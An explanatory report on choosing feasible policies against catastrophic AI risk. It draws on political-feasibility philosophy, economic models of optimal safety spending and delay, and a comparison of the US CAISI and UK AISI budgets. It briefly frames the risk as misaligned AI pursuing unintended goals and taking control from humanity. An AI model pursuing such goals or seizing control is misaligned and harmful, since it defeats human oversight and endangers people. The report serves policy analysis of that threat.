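# Choosing feasible policies against catastrophic AI risk when money, delay and political support are limited

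## What choice do policymakers face, and what makes an option feasible?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control from it. One possible cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Governments have many ways to lower the risk, from asking companies for paperwork to stopping AI development worldwide, but the measures that would lower it most tend to be the ones governments are least likely to take. Policymakers therefore have to consider both how much a measure would help and whether it could happen.

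Suppose a lawmaker puts the risk of an AI catastrophe over the coming decades at 20 percent and has three proposals to choose from. The figures are illustrative.

- A long international halt to the development of more capable AI would cut the risk to 5 percent. It has a 2 percent chance of adoption.
- A domestic licensing rule, under which companies need a permit before they train or release their most capable models, would cut the risk to 16 percent. Its chance is 35 percent.
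- A reporting duty, under which companies must tell an agency about their largest training runs and any serious accidents, would cut the risk to 19.5 percent. It would almost certainly pass, say with a chance of 95 percent.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a similar halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the US and China would cap the size of training runs, ban research leading towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to check that members comply. They also say that the political will for this does not yet exist.

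In the example, the halt reduces the risk by 15 percentage points, the licensing rule by 4, and the reporting duty by half a point. Percentage points measure absolute changes in probability, whereas "cuts the risk by a fifth" could describe a fall from 20 percent to 16 or from 1 percent to 0.8. Provided its costs did not outweigh those 15 points, the halt is the first-best policy, the one an analyst would pick if they ignored what governments will adopt and can carry out. The second-best policy is the best one available once some condition of the first-best policy fails, for instance because China will not sign. Economists have proved that the second-best policy need not be the option most similar to the first-best one.

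So a lot hangs on those chances of 2, 35 and 95 percent. Chances of what, though, and for whom?

### What "feasible" means

Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that analysts use "political feasibility" much less precisely than "economic" or "technical" feasibility, and the complaint still holds. People often call a policy "infeasible" when they mean that it would require giving up a lot. A halt would forgo many of the benefits of AI, which is a reason to oppose it, but Southwood argues in *The feasibility issue* that how much we would lose by doing something is a separate question from whether anyone can do it. People also say "infeasible" when they mean "unlikely". Southwood's counterexample is an Australian invasion of Tuvalu, which Australia could carry out but almost certainly never will.

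A conditional question handles both cases: if this actor tried, how likely would success be? Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes it as

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here SF(O) is the degree of feasibility of an outcome O, and max A is the available action that gives O the best chance. The low chance of breaking a window by staring at it does not show whether breaking it is feasible, since someone could throw a brick instead. The formula also leaves out how much effort an action takes. Betting all one's money on black at a casino is easy but doubles the money slightly less than half the time, while an exhausting plan that reliably works is highly feasible. "Trying" has to mean a sustained attempt, as *Feasibility* (2016) specifies, so that giving up early does not count as proof that the outcome was impossible.

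For policy, then, feasibility is the chance that a given actor, trying within a given time, gets a policy adopted, enforced and kept.

### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith proposed two tests of feasibility, which Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). The categorical test rules out any option that conflicts with a hard constraint. The comparative test ranks the remaining options by how likely the actor is to succeed if they try, given the soft constraints.

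Logic and the laws of nature are the clearest hard constraints. For example, a rule that every AI developer must stay six months ahead of its closest rival would be logically impossible to follow, since two rivals can't each be ahead of the other. It is less clear whether missing technology counts as a hard constraint. Hamlin describes hard constraints as holding always and everywhere, which would exclude it, but Lawford-Smith allows for hard constraints that change over time, such as things nobody can do now but somebody may be able to do later.

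Many AI policy proposals face hard constraints. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the international proposals for controlling AI chips and finds that they depend on tools that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. But a hard constraint on one way of carrying out a policy need not rule out the policy. A halt, for example, might be verified without these tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away, if governments let them in.

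Soft constraints make success less likely but not impossible. For a US licensing rule, they include the votes in both chambers of Congress, the responsible agency's budget, industry lobbying and the fear of losing ground to China. Public opinion is another soft constraint, and it currently seems to be loosening. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area, while 21 percent supported them. Fewer than two in ten expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It is much less clear whether people who dislike a local data centre will reward a senator for voting for a licensing rule.

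### The answer depends on the actor and the date

Lawford-Smith's formula assumes that one particular actor tries, but not that anyone else does. Other people's motives therefore count as soft constraints, while the actor's own reluctance does not count. In her example, Kim Jong-un could lift North Korea's exit restrictions tomorrow, so allowing emigration is highly feasible for him. Taking in North Korean immigrants is barely feasible for Australia, because Kim would have to act first.

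The feasibility of an AI policy also depends on who is acting. A company can easily delay the release of a model it built, but the US government's power to delay that release is less clear. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14,409, which recognises the risks of frontier AI, does not specify who may order a deployment halted and expressly does not authorise mandatory approval before release. An agency working under that order therefore cannot block a release by refusing a permit. It can still ask the company to wait, and this sometimes works. OpenAI delayed GPT 5.6 at the government's request, under protest. A single legislator has neither the company's control over the release nor the government's leverage.

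For a licensing statute, the order changes. A company can lobby, and an agency can advise. A president can propose a bill and sign it, but needs majorities in both chambers. Silva (2019) discusses a parallel case, US health-care reform, in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. A group of volunteers with day jobs would have to change the minds of voters and politicians, which takes years and a lot of money, whereas a senator can make the bill more likely to pass just by voting for it. The senator may lose the next election as a result, but Silva counts that as a drawback of the vote that does not affect its feasibility.

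The international halt is the hardest option to assign to an actor. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an actor only if it has a procedure for deciding together, and the United States and China have none for AI development. Southwood sees a general weakness in this account, since many of the most important political questions are about whether a disunited set of actors can unite. The workable approach is to treat one government as the actor and the other's response as a soft constraint.

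Feasibility also changes over time, and some constraints change faster than others. Political support can shift quickly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed coordinated checkpoints on AI capabilities, and *The Law of Stop* recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Technology changes more slowly. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring processor for AI chips in under two years. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed hardware-enabled enforcement among the missing tools. The two are compatible because the 2024 estimate described what a serious effort could achieve, and nobody had committed to that effort.

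This is where political will comes in: how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept to reduce the risk. Someone planning a campaign needs to know more than the chance of success if the president tries. They also need the chance that the president will try. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that both are legitimate senses of "feasible" with different uses. The conditional sense helps to settle who deserves blame for inaction, and the predictive sense helps to decide where to put limited resources. The link between them is simple, if the policy has no chance without the attempt:

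chance of success = chance that the actor tries × chance of success if the actor tries

Suppose a US president who pushed hard for the halt would have a 10 percent chance of success, and there is a 20 percent chance that a president will push hard. Multiplying these gives the 2 percent in the opening example. An outside adviser should plan around that figure, but the president should use 10 percent, because the lower figure treats the president's own possible unwillingness as an obstacle.

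### Adoption, enforcement and durability

A policy can pass and then fail for lack of enforcement, or work well for a year until a new government repeals it. The chances of passing, being enforced and lasting therefore need separate estimates. If the licensing rule has a 35 percent chance of passing, a 60 percent chance of proper enforcement once it has passed, and a 70 percent chance of lasting after that, its overall feasibility is 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 15 percent, so the figure in the opening list was too high.

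Enforcement is the usual worry about treaties. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) identifies sovereignty and verification as the standard barriers to international control of AI chips, because states dislike admitting inspectors and nobody can tell who is cheating without them. Durability gets less attention, but agreements can last longer than one might expect. The US AI Safety Institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived its 2025 reorganisation into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by May 2026 they extended to Microsoft, Google and xAI.

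A feasible policy has to last only for its intended term. Broad limits on AI development would forgo its benefits for as long as they applied, so most proposals plan for an end, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Some philosophers would leave durability out of the definition of feasibility. In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens (2014) points out that balancing a spinning top on its point is feasible even though a nudge will knock it over, and he treats stability as a desirable feature of an outcome. Policymakers can easily avoid this dispute by including the time span in the outcome itself. A ten-year halt that collapses after one year then counts as a one-year halt, which is a different and probably much less valuable outcome.

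### The feasibility frontier

Wiens also offers a rival account of feasibility as a whole, based on the production possibility frontier in economics. That frontier is the boundary around all the combinations of goods that an economy could make with its labour, capital and know-how. Wiens extends the idea from goods to political outcomes, and from economic inputs to all-purpose resources, which include institutional capacity and political will as well as money and technology. On his account, an outcome is feasible only if people could get from their present stock of resources to one that would be enough to produce it. The feasibility frontier is the boundary around all the outcomes that people could produce with such stocks.

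The main advantage of this picture is that it considers constraints together. Wiens imagines a reform that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A society might be able to meet each requirement separately but not all four together, because increasing one resource uses up another. Hamlin uses the term co-feasibility for whether requirements can be met together. For example, a government setting up a licensing agency may have enough money to hire engineers who understand frontier models or to build secure facilities for testing them, but not both. Wiens also allows a society to invest some of its present resources to have more later. An agency that spends two years reading company reports may end up with staff who could run a licensing scheme.

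Wiens thinks dividing constraints into hard and soft is misleading, because there are hard limits to how much money, institutional capacity or motivation anyone can obtain. Silva replies that those limits were already hard constraints, and that many soft constraints remain below them. He adds that resources belong to particular actors, so knowing a society's total resources is little help in judging what a senator can do. He also doesn't see why the feasibility of baking a chocolate cake on Sunday should depend on whether the baker could make every other dish they like that day.

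Silva seems right about the actors. The cake example is less convincing for AI policy, because rival measures compete for the same few committee hours and the same small pool of engineers. A lawmaker who assesses each bill alone will overestimate what can pass in a session. Wiens himself doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. The frontier is more useful as a reminder to list everything a policy needs and check the list as a whole, while the conditional probability can provide the numerical estimate.

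### Two hard cases

Some policies look infeasible only because everyone believes they are. For example, 65 of 100 US senators might be willing to back a licensing bill if they expected it to pass, while each of them thinks only 40 would. Nobody then sponsors the bill, and the senators take the lack of a sponsor as evidence that support is low.

Something like this happens with climate policy. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) reports that many climate policies have the support of two-thirds or more of the US public, but 80 to 90 percent of Americans underestimate that support, often by 20 percentage points or more. *Americans and policymakers underestimate endorsement for the most popular climate solution narrative* reports that both the public and 500 local policymakers greatly underestimated how popular proactive approaches were.

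On the conditional definition, the imagined bill is feasible and the senators are mistaken. One of them could collect private pledges that take effect only once 60 colleagues have signed, and this would probably succeed. The false belief lowers the chance that anyone tries. If no such action existed, the bill would not be feasible. Wiens describes well-meaning actors who don't cooperate because the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do their part, and he suggests that economic cooperation between the world wars broke down this way. Two governments that each suspect the other of secretly training a more powerful model may be in the same position. If so, their mistrust is a real soft constraint, and reducing it requires inspections or some other source of assurance. The climate surveys are also a limited guide because they measure general opinion, and a senator's fear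 of donors or party leaders may be quite accurate.

Conversely, a government can enact a policy that nobody can enforce. In Southwood's example, the Australian government can certainly ban recreational drugs but has no reasonable prospect of eradicating them, however hard it tries. Policymakers can avoid confusing the two by stating the outcome precisely. Agreeing a treaty that caps the size of training runs can be far more feasible than ensuring that nobody trains above the cap. Scher and Thiergart explain that developers can spread one large training run over many smaller data centres, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors who watched only the giant sites could miss it. Detecting such runs would take either better technology or much more intrusive access, which depends on political will.

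The reporting duty deserves the same scrutiny, despite its 95 percent figure. Congress could pass it easily and companies could file every form on time, but if no one at the agency can tell an alarming report from a routine one, the duty will not reduce risk by the expected half point.

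## How much spending and delay would an unconstrained analysis recommend?

Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe has to compare dollars with lives. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure is based only on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, and none of them would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

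Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers find these figures by asking people directly or by looking at their behavior, such as what they pay for bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

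*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). This is a one-off sum that protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the sum over that period comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

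Jones supports this with a comparison to Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent, and the US gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in economic activity to limit deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. The US response shows that a rich country will accept losses of this size, though Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow, society would be willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

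A price estimated from small risks may not apply to large ones. A 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger than the 1 in 10,000 risk typically used in surveys, and someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the larger one. Jones's full model accounts for part of this problem, because each additional dollar of spending reduces well-being more as consumption falls.

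### Jones's model

The model has one typical person, who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and risk reduction *x*. At the end of a period of *T* years, everyone either dies or survives. The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the risk of extinction given spending x, V is the value of life afterward if humanity survives, and β discounts that value because it comes later. Spending lowers living standards for one period but raises the chance of having any later periods.

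Jones assumes that risk falls with spending along this curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx)

N is the number of people, and α measures how effective their spending is. Jones calculates α from a more intuitive number, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year of GDP would remove.

| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
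| φ | Share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year of GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| T | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| V/u′ | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| θ | How fast extra consumption loses its value | 2 | fixed |
| β | Discount factor, at about 1% a year | 0.99^T | follows T |
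| W_F | Weight on future generations | 0 | 0 |

In the baseline case, half of the 1 percent risk remains whatever anyone does. Spending one year's GDP halves the rest, which lowers the total risk to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and each further year's GDP reduces the risk by half as much as the one before.

The best amount of spending satisfies the first-order condition

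u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what one more dollar of consumption is worth today. The right side is what that dollar would be worth if it went on safety, which is the fall in risk it buys multiplied by the value of future life. If the right side is larger, people should spend more. Jones rearranges the condition to show what drives the answer:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of life in years of consumption)

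where *s* is the share of GDP that goes on safety, and η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent increase in spending. For a cautious estimate, Jones takes η to be 0.01, the risk to be 1 percent and a life to be worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

With the full curve, the optimal share at baseline is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Halving the starting risk reduces the share to 8.3 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2 percent. Giving some weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the share from its baseline to 29.5 percent. The share falls below baseline when ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that a year of GDP removes, is either low or high. If ξ is 20 percent, the optimal share is 7.2 percent because spending removes too little risk to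 justify more. If ξ is 80 percent, the share is 12.5 percent because less spending is needed.

### When should society spend nothing?

Sometimes even the first dollar isn't worth spending. By Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP is the share of one year's GDP that society would be willing to pay to remove all the removable risk. At baseline it is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and society should spend. The left side would fall to 0.6 if spending were one-fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the starting risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. In either case, the best amount to spend would be zero.

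Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, or roughly $2.3 trillion a year for the US. It was zero in 33 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs in which optimal spending was zero fell to 13 percent.

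However, these results fail a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The policy would cost four times what it is worth, so it can't be optimal. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. The rough calculation spreads the $100,000 over the years before the danger arrives, but the model does not.

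Correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the benefit by ten. Optimal spending at baseline then becomes zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. The figure of 15.8 percent is still correct for someone who starts from a risk of 10 percent and accepts Jones's other assumptions. The model therefore supports very large spending only if the initial risk is well above its baseline.

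This makes the dispute over the size of the risk much more important. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and either answer would justify spending. But Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* lists biases that may affect such surveys. It also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, who complained that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already fear extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a global ban). A group of forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38 percent, well under the 2.4 percent threshold.

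The effectiveness of spending is even less certain, because nobody has measured how past safety budgets changed the chance of extinction. Jones chose ξ = 0.5 as a plausible middle value. Lashkari makes a related point about the Covid comparison. During Covid, people knew the costs and could count the deaths, but with AI it isn't clear what the money would achieve.

### A priced list of projects

Shulman and Thornley avoid assuming a curve by starting from things the US government could fund. Their list covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and they project that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in a few steps:

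- With fewer than 9 billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
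- Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade and all the costs at the start, leaves $646 billion.

So the list is worth at least $646 billion and costs less than $400 billion. Americans already alive would gain about 80 percent of the life-years saved, and their share alone is worth some $517 billion. With less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

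The objection about small risks has little force here, because a fall of 0.055 percentage points over ten years is about 1 in 18,000 a year, and people do pay to avoid risks of that size. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point fall in the risk of catastrophe, which seems modest but is still a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claiming that the policies on their list would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

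Little of the $319.6 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for AI. Most is for biodefence and a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance research "might cost up to $10 billion", which is about 3 percent of the total and less than two days of spending at Jones's average rate.

The gap comes from how the analyses model spending, not from different views of how dangerous AI is. Shulman and Thornley's own estimate of existential risk over the century is close to 10 percent, which is higher than Jones's baseline. But they counted only the cost of AI research projects they could name, and there were few of these for a government to fund. Jones's curve isn't based on specific projects. It assumes that more money always buys more safety, even after the first trillion dollars, and doesn't account for whether there are enough researchers to spend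 it.

The two analyses also differ on how much initial spending achieves. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from their list. Some of the difference arises because they include nuclear war and pandemics, where the remedies are better understood. Both could still be roughly right if a few cheap projects do a lot of good and further spending does much less. The $10 billion is also a poor guide to how much to spend on AI safety. If the AI projects produced a tenth of the total reduction, they would be worth about $65 billion, and many more of them would pass the same test.

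### What would people give up for certain safety?

Willingness to pay is the most that people would give up for a given reduction in risk, whether or not anyone can achieve that reduction. Growiec and Prettner calculate it for a planner acting for all humanity, comparing a risky AI takeover with one that is certain to go well. Their main case assumes that AI makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year and that the planner discounts the future at 3 percent.

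The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. It would give up only slightly more, 92 percent, to avoid certain extinction a century after the takeover, because discounting gives less weight to a distant disaster. Even if the risk were a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year to avoid it.

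These losses would be far less painful than the percentages suggest. Losing 87.5 percent of consumption leaves an eighth of it, and an economy growing at 30 percent a year makes up an eightfold loss in about seven years. The planner is mostly giving up wealth that doesn't exist yet, so the result can't be read as a budget for a government today. It is also the amount worth giving up for complete safety, which no available policy provides.

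Growiec and Prettner identify another problem with using the value of a statistical life. Valuing extinction as the sum of everyone's deaths treats a 1 percent chance that all 8 billion people die as equivalent to the certain death of 80 million. But humanity can recover from the deaths of 80 million people, because the survivors can have children, and it cannot recover from extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest this is why people may accept more risk for themselves than they would want for humanity. If so, the standard method understates the value of preventing extinction. Extending prices from small risks to large ones probably overstates it, and it is hard to say which error is bigger.

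### Growth against the risk of extinction

Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. But delay has its own drawbacks and needs a separate analysis. In the 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma*, Jones imagined a society that can use AI to grow by 10 percent a year but faces a constant annual risk of extinction while it does. It can stop at any time with no further risk. The longer it continues, the richer people get and the more likely they are to die.

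Lashkari writes the problem as choosing the number of years T to maximise e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)), where g is the growth rate and δ is now the annual risk. The solution is to stop when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a person's annual consumption. Lashkari puts it at about 6 today, or $250,000. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the right side is 10. Society should therefore use AI at first and stop once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

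How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction (θ = 1), society should continue for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster (θ = 2), society should stop after about four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of 4.4 percent, because people who already have plenty would be risking their lives for little gain. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) notes that, in Jones's paper, society should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because lives are then at risk whether society continues or stops.

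Growiec and Prettner's results are even more sensitive. In their model, a planner with θ = 1 would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 45 percent in return for 30 percent growth. With θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 percent, and with θ = 2 it is about 0.001 percent. Economists estimate θ from ordinary choices about saving and risk, so it is doubtful that θ alone can determine how much extinction risk humanity ought to accept. Growiec and Prettner call this uncharted territory and urge caution about their results.

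### Risk per year and risk per step

Jones's 2024 model assumes that halting AI progress is safe. If it isn't, delay can increase the total risk, depending on how the risk accumulates.

Many authors distinguish state risk, which accrues with time, from transition risk, which accrues with each gain in capability. Keeping nuclear weapons on alert is a state risk because each year brings another chance of war, and a society that does so for twice as long runs about twice the risk. Training the first AI system that could overpower its developers is a transition risk. It is dangerous whether it happens in 2027 or 2037, and waiting doesn't in itself make it safer. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the term "transition risk" comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, and Bostrom had earlier called it step risk.

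Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this split to argue that faster progress can lower the total risk. If a dangerous technology already exists, growth brings technical solutions sooner, which shortens the time people are exposed to it. Growth also makes people richer and so willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

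For example, suppose a society has ten capability steps ahead of it, each with a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe, and faces a time-based risk of 0.2 percent a year until it finishes them. If it takes ten years, the total risk is about 6.8 percent. If it takes five years, the step-based risk stays the same, the time-based risk halves, and the total falls to about 5.8 percent. But if rushing leaves less time for testing and doubles the risk of each step to 1 percent, the total rises to about 10.5 percent.

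Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this last case. In a passage from their paper reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, they explain that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The best rate of growth is then finite, though still above zero as long as there is any time-based risk. The 2024 version of their paper also specifies a "sector-neutral acceleration", one that speeds up every field equally, so the result doesn't support faster AI development without matching progress in AI safety.

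For AI, then, a delay is useful mainly for the safety work people do in the meantime. Under a rule Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work increases the chance of a good outcome by a larger proportion than the background hazard reduces it.

### How long should the world wait?

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if the only aim is to help people alive now. He compares launching it to risky heart surgery. The patient will die before long without the surgery, but may die at once or live many more years with it.

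In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately with a risk *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The threshold is that high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

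The more useful version of the model lets people wait while safety improves. Without discounting, the best delays are as follows.

| Yearly fall in the risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

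The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10 percent fall takes a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. The recommended delay is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent makes people value the extra centuries less, and lengthens the 8-month delay in the table to 2.6 years.

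The delays are short because of the background hazard. If people have 40 years left on average, about 1 in 40 dies each year, so a year's delay means that 2.5 percent of the people the launch is meant to save die before it happens. Waiting is justified only if safety work improves the odds by more than that. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would use a much smaller hazard, because ordinary deaths don't threaten the species. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, an illustrative figure, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 29 years instead of 8 months, even though both calculations assume the same 20 percent initial risk from AI and 10 percent yearly progress in reducing it.

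Replying to a critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse the existing-people view all things considered, and that he examined it as one part of a more complicated ethics. The critic still expected people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

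A 29-year wait would also require safety work to keep improving at the same rate throughout, which Bostrom thinks unlikely. He expects moderate progress while researchers can study only weaker systems. Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, he expects several weeks or months of very rapid progress, because researchers can test the system itself. About a year of fast progress would follow, then several slower years, and finally a long period with very little. On these assumptions, the best time to pause is after the system exists and before its wide release, usually for some months or a few years. In some scenarios it is even better to hurry through the earlier stage. These rates are guesses, and the advice to hurry depends entirely on them. If researchers learned as much from today's models as from the final one, there would be no reason to wait for the final system before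 pausing.

In the last version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and developers test it as they work on it. The riskier the system, the more likely it is to fail each test. Under the best plan, the launch date depends on the results. Developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision.

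## How far do actual spending and political support fall short?

The US government's main body for testing advanced AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $11 million, as NIST's Gates and Szakal (2026) show in *NIST Budget Update*. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI research over a decade, or about $1 billion a year, which is roughly 90 times CAISI's budget.

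Britain spends more. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most powerful models before release, had £66 million in 2025/26. The science and technology department then planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists alongside larger sums for biosecurity and cyber defence. If the extra money covers the same four years as the earlier plan, AISI will have about £90 million a year.

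The table compares these budgets with each country's GDP (about $30 trillion for the US and £3 trillion for the UK) and with AI capital spending. The figure for AI capital spending is $400 billion, roughly what the largest US technology companies invested in 2025, mostly in data centres. The exchange rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which values the £120 million at $161 million.

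| Body | Yearly budget | Per $1 million of national GDP | Per $1 million of AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million | $0.37 | $28 |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $28 million | $0.93 | $70 |
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | $22 | $220 |
| AISI, with the extra money | £90 million | $30 | $300 |

As percentages of GDP, CAISI's 2026 budget is 0.00004 percent and AISI's 2025/26 budget is 0.002 percent.

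### What the budgets leave out

Both countries also put resources into relevant work outside these two bodies' budgets. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in 2026. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts CAISI's share at $10 million, slightly less than NIST's own figures do. US intelligence agencies and national laboratories also study AI threats. In Britain, AISI's £66 million excludes its computing power. AISI has priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion, which other researchers also use. If it used a tenth of their capacity and they lasted five years, that would be worth another £30 million a year.

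But some of the money has little to do with catastrophe. Gates and Szakal explain that CAISI's increase to $28 million would partly go toward speeding up the "global adoption of American AI" and helping US companies dominate foreign competitors. CAISI would also test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and study Chinese models. Gates and Szakal don't mention loss of control.

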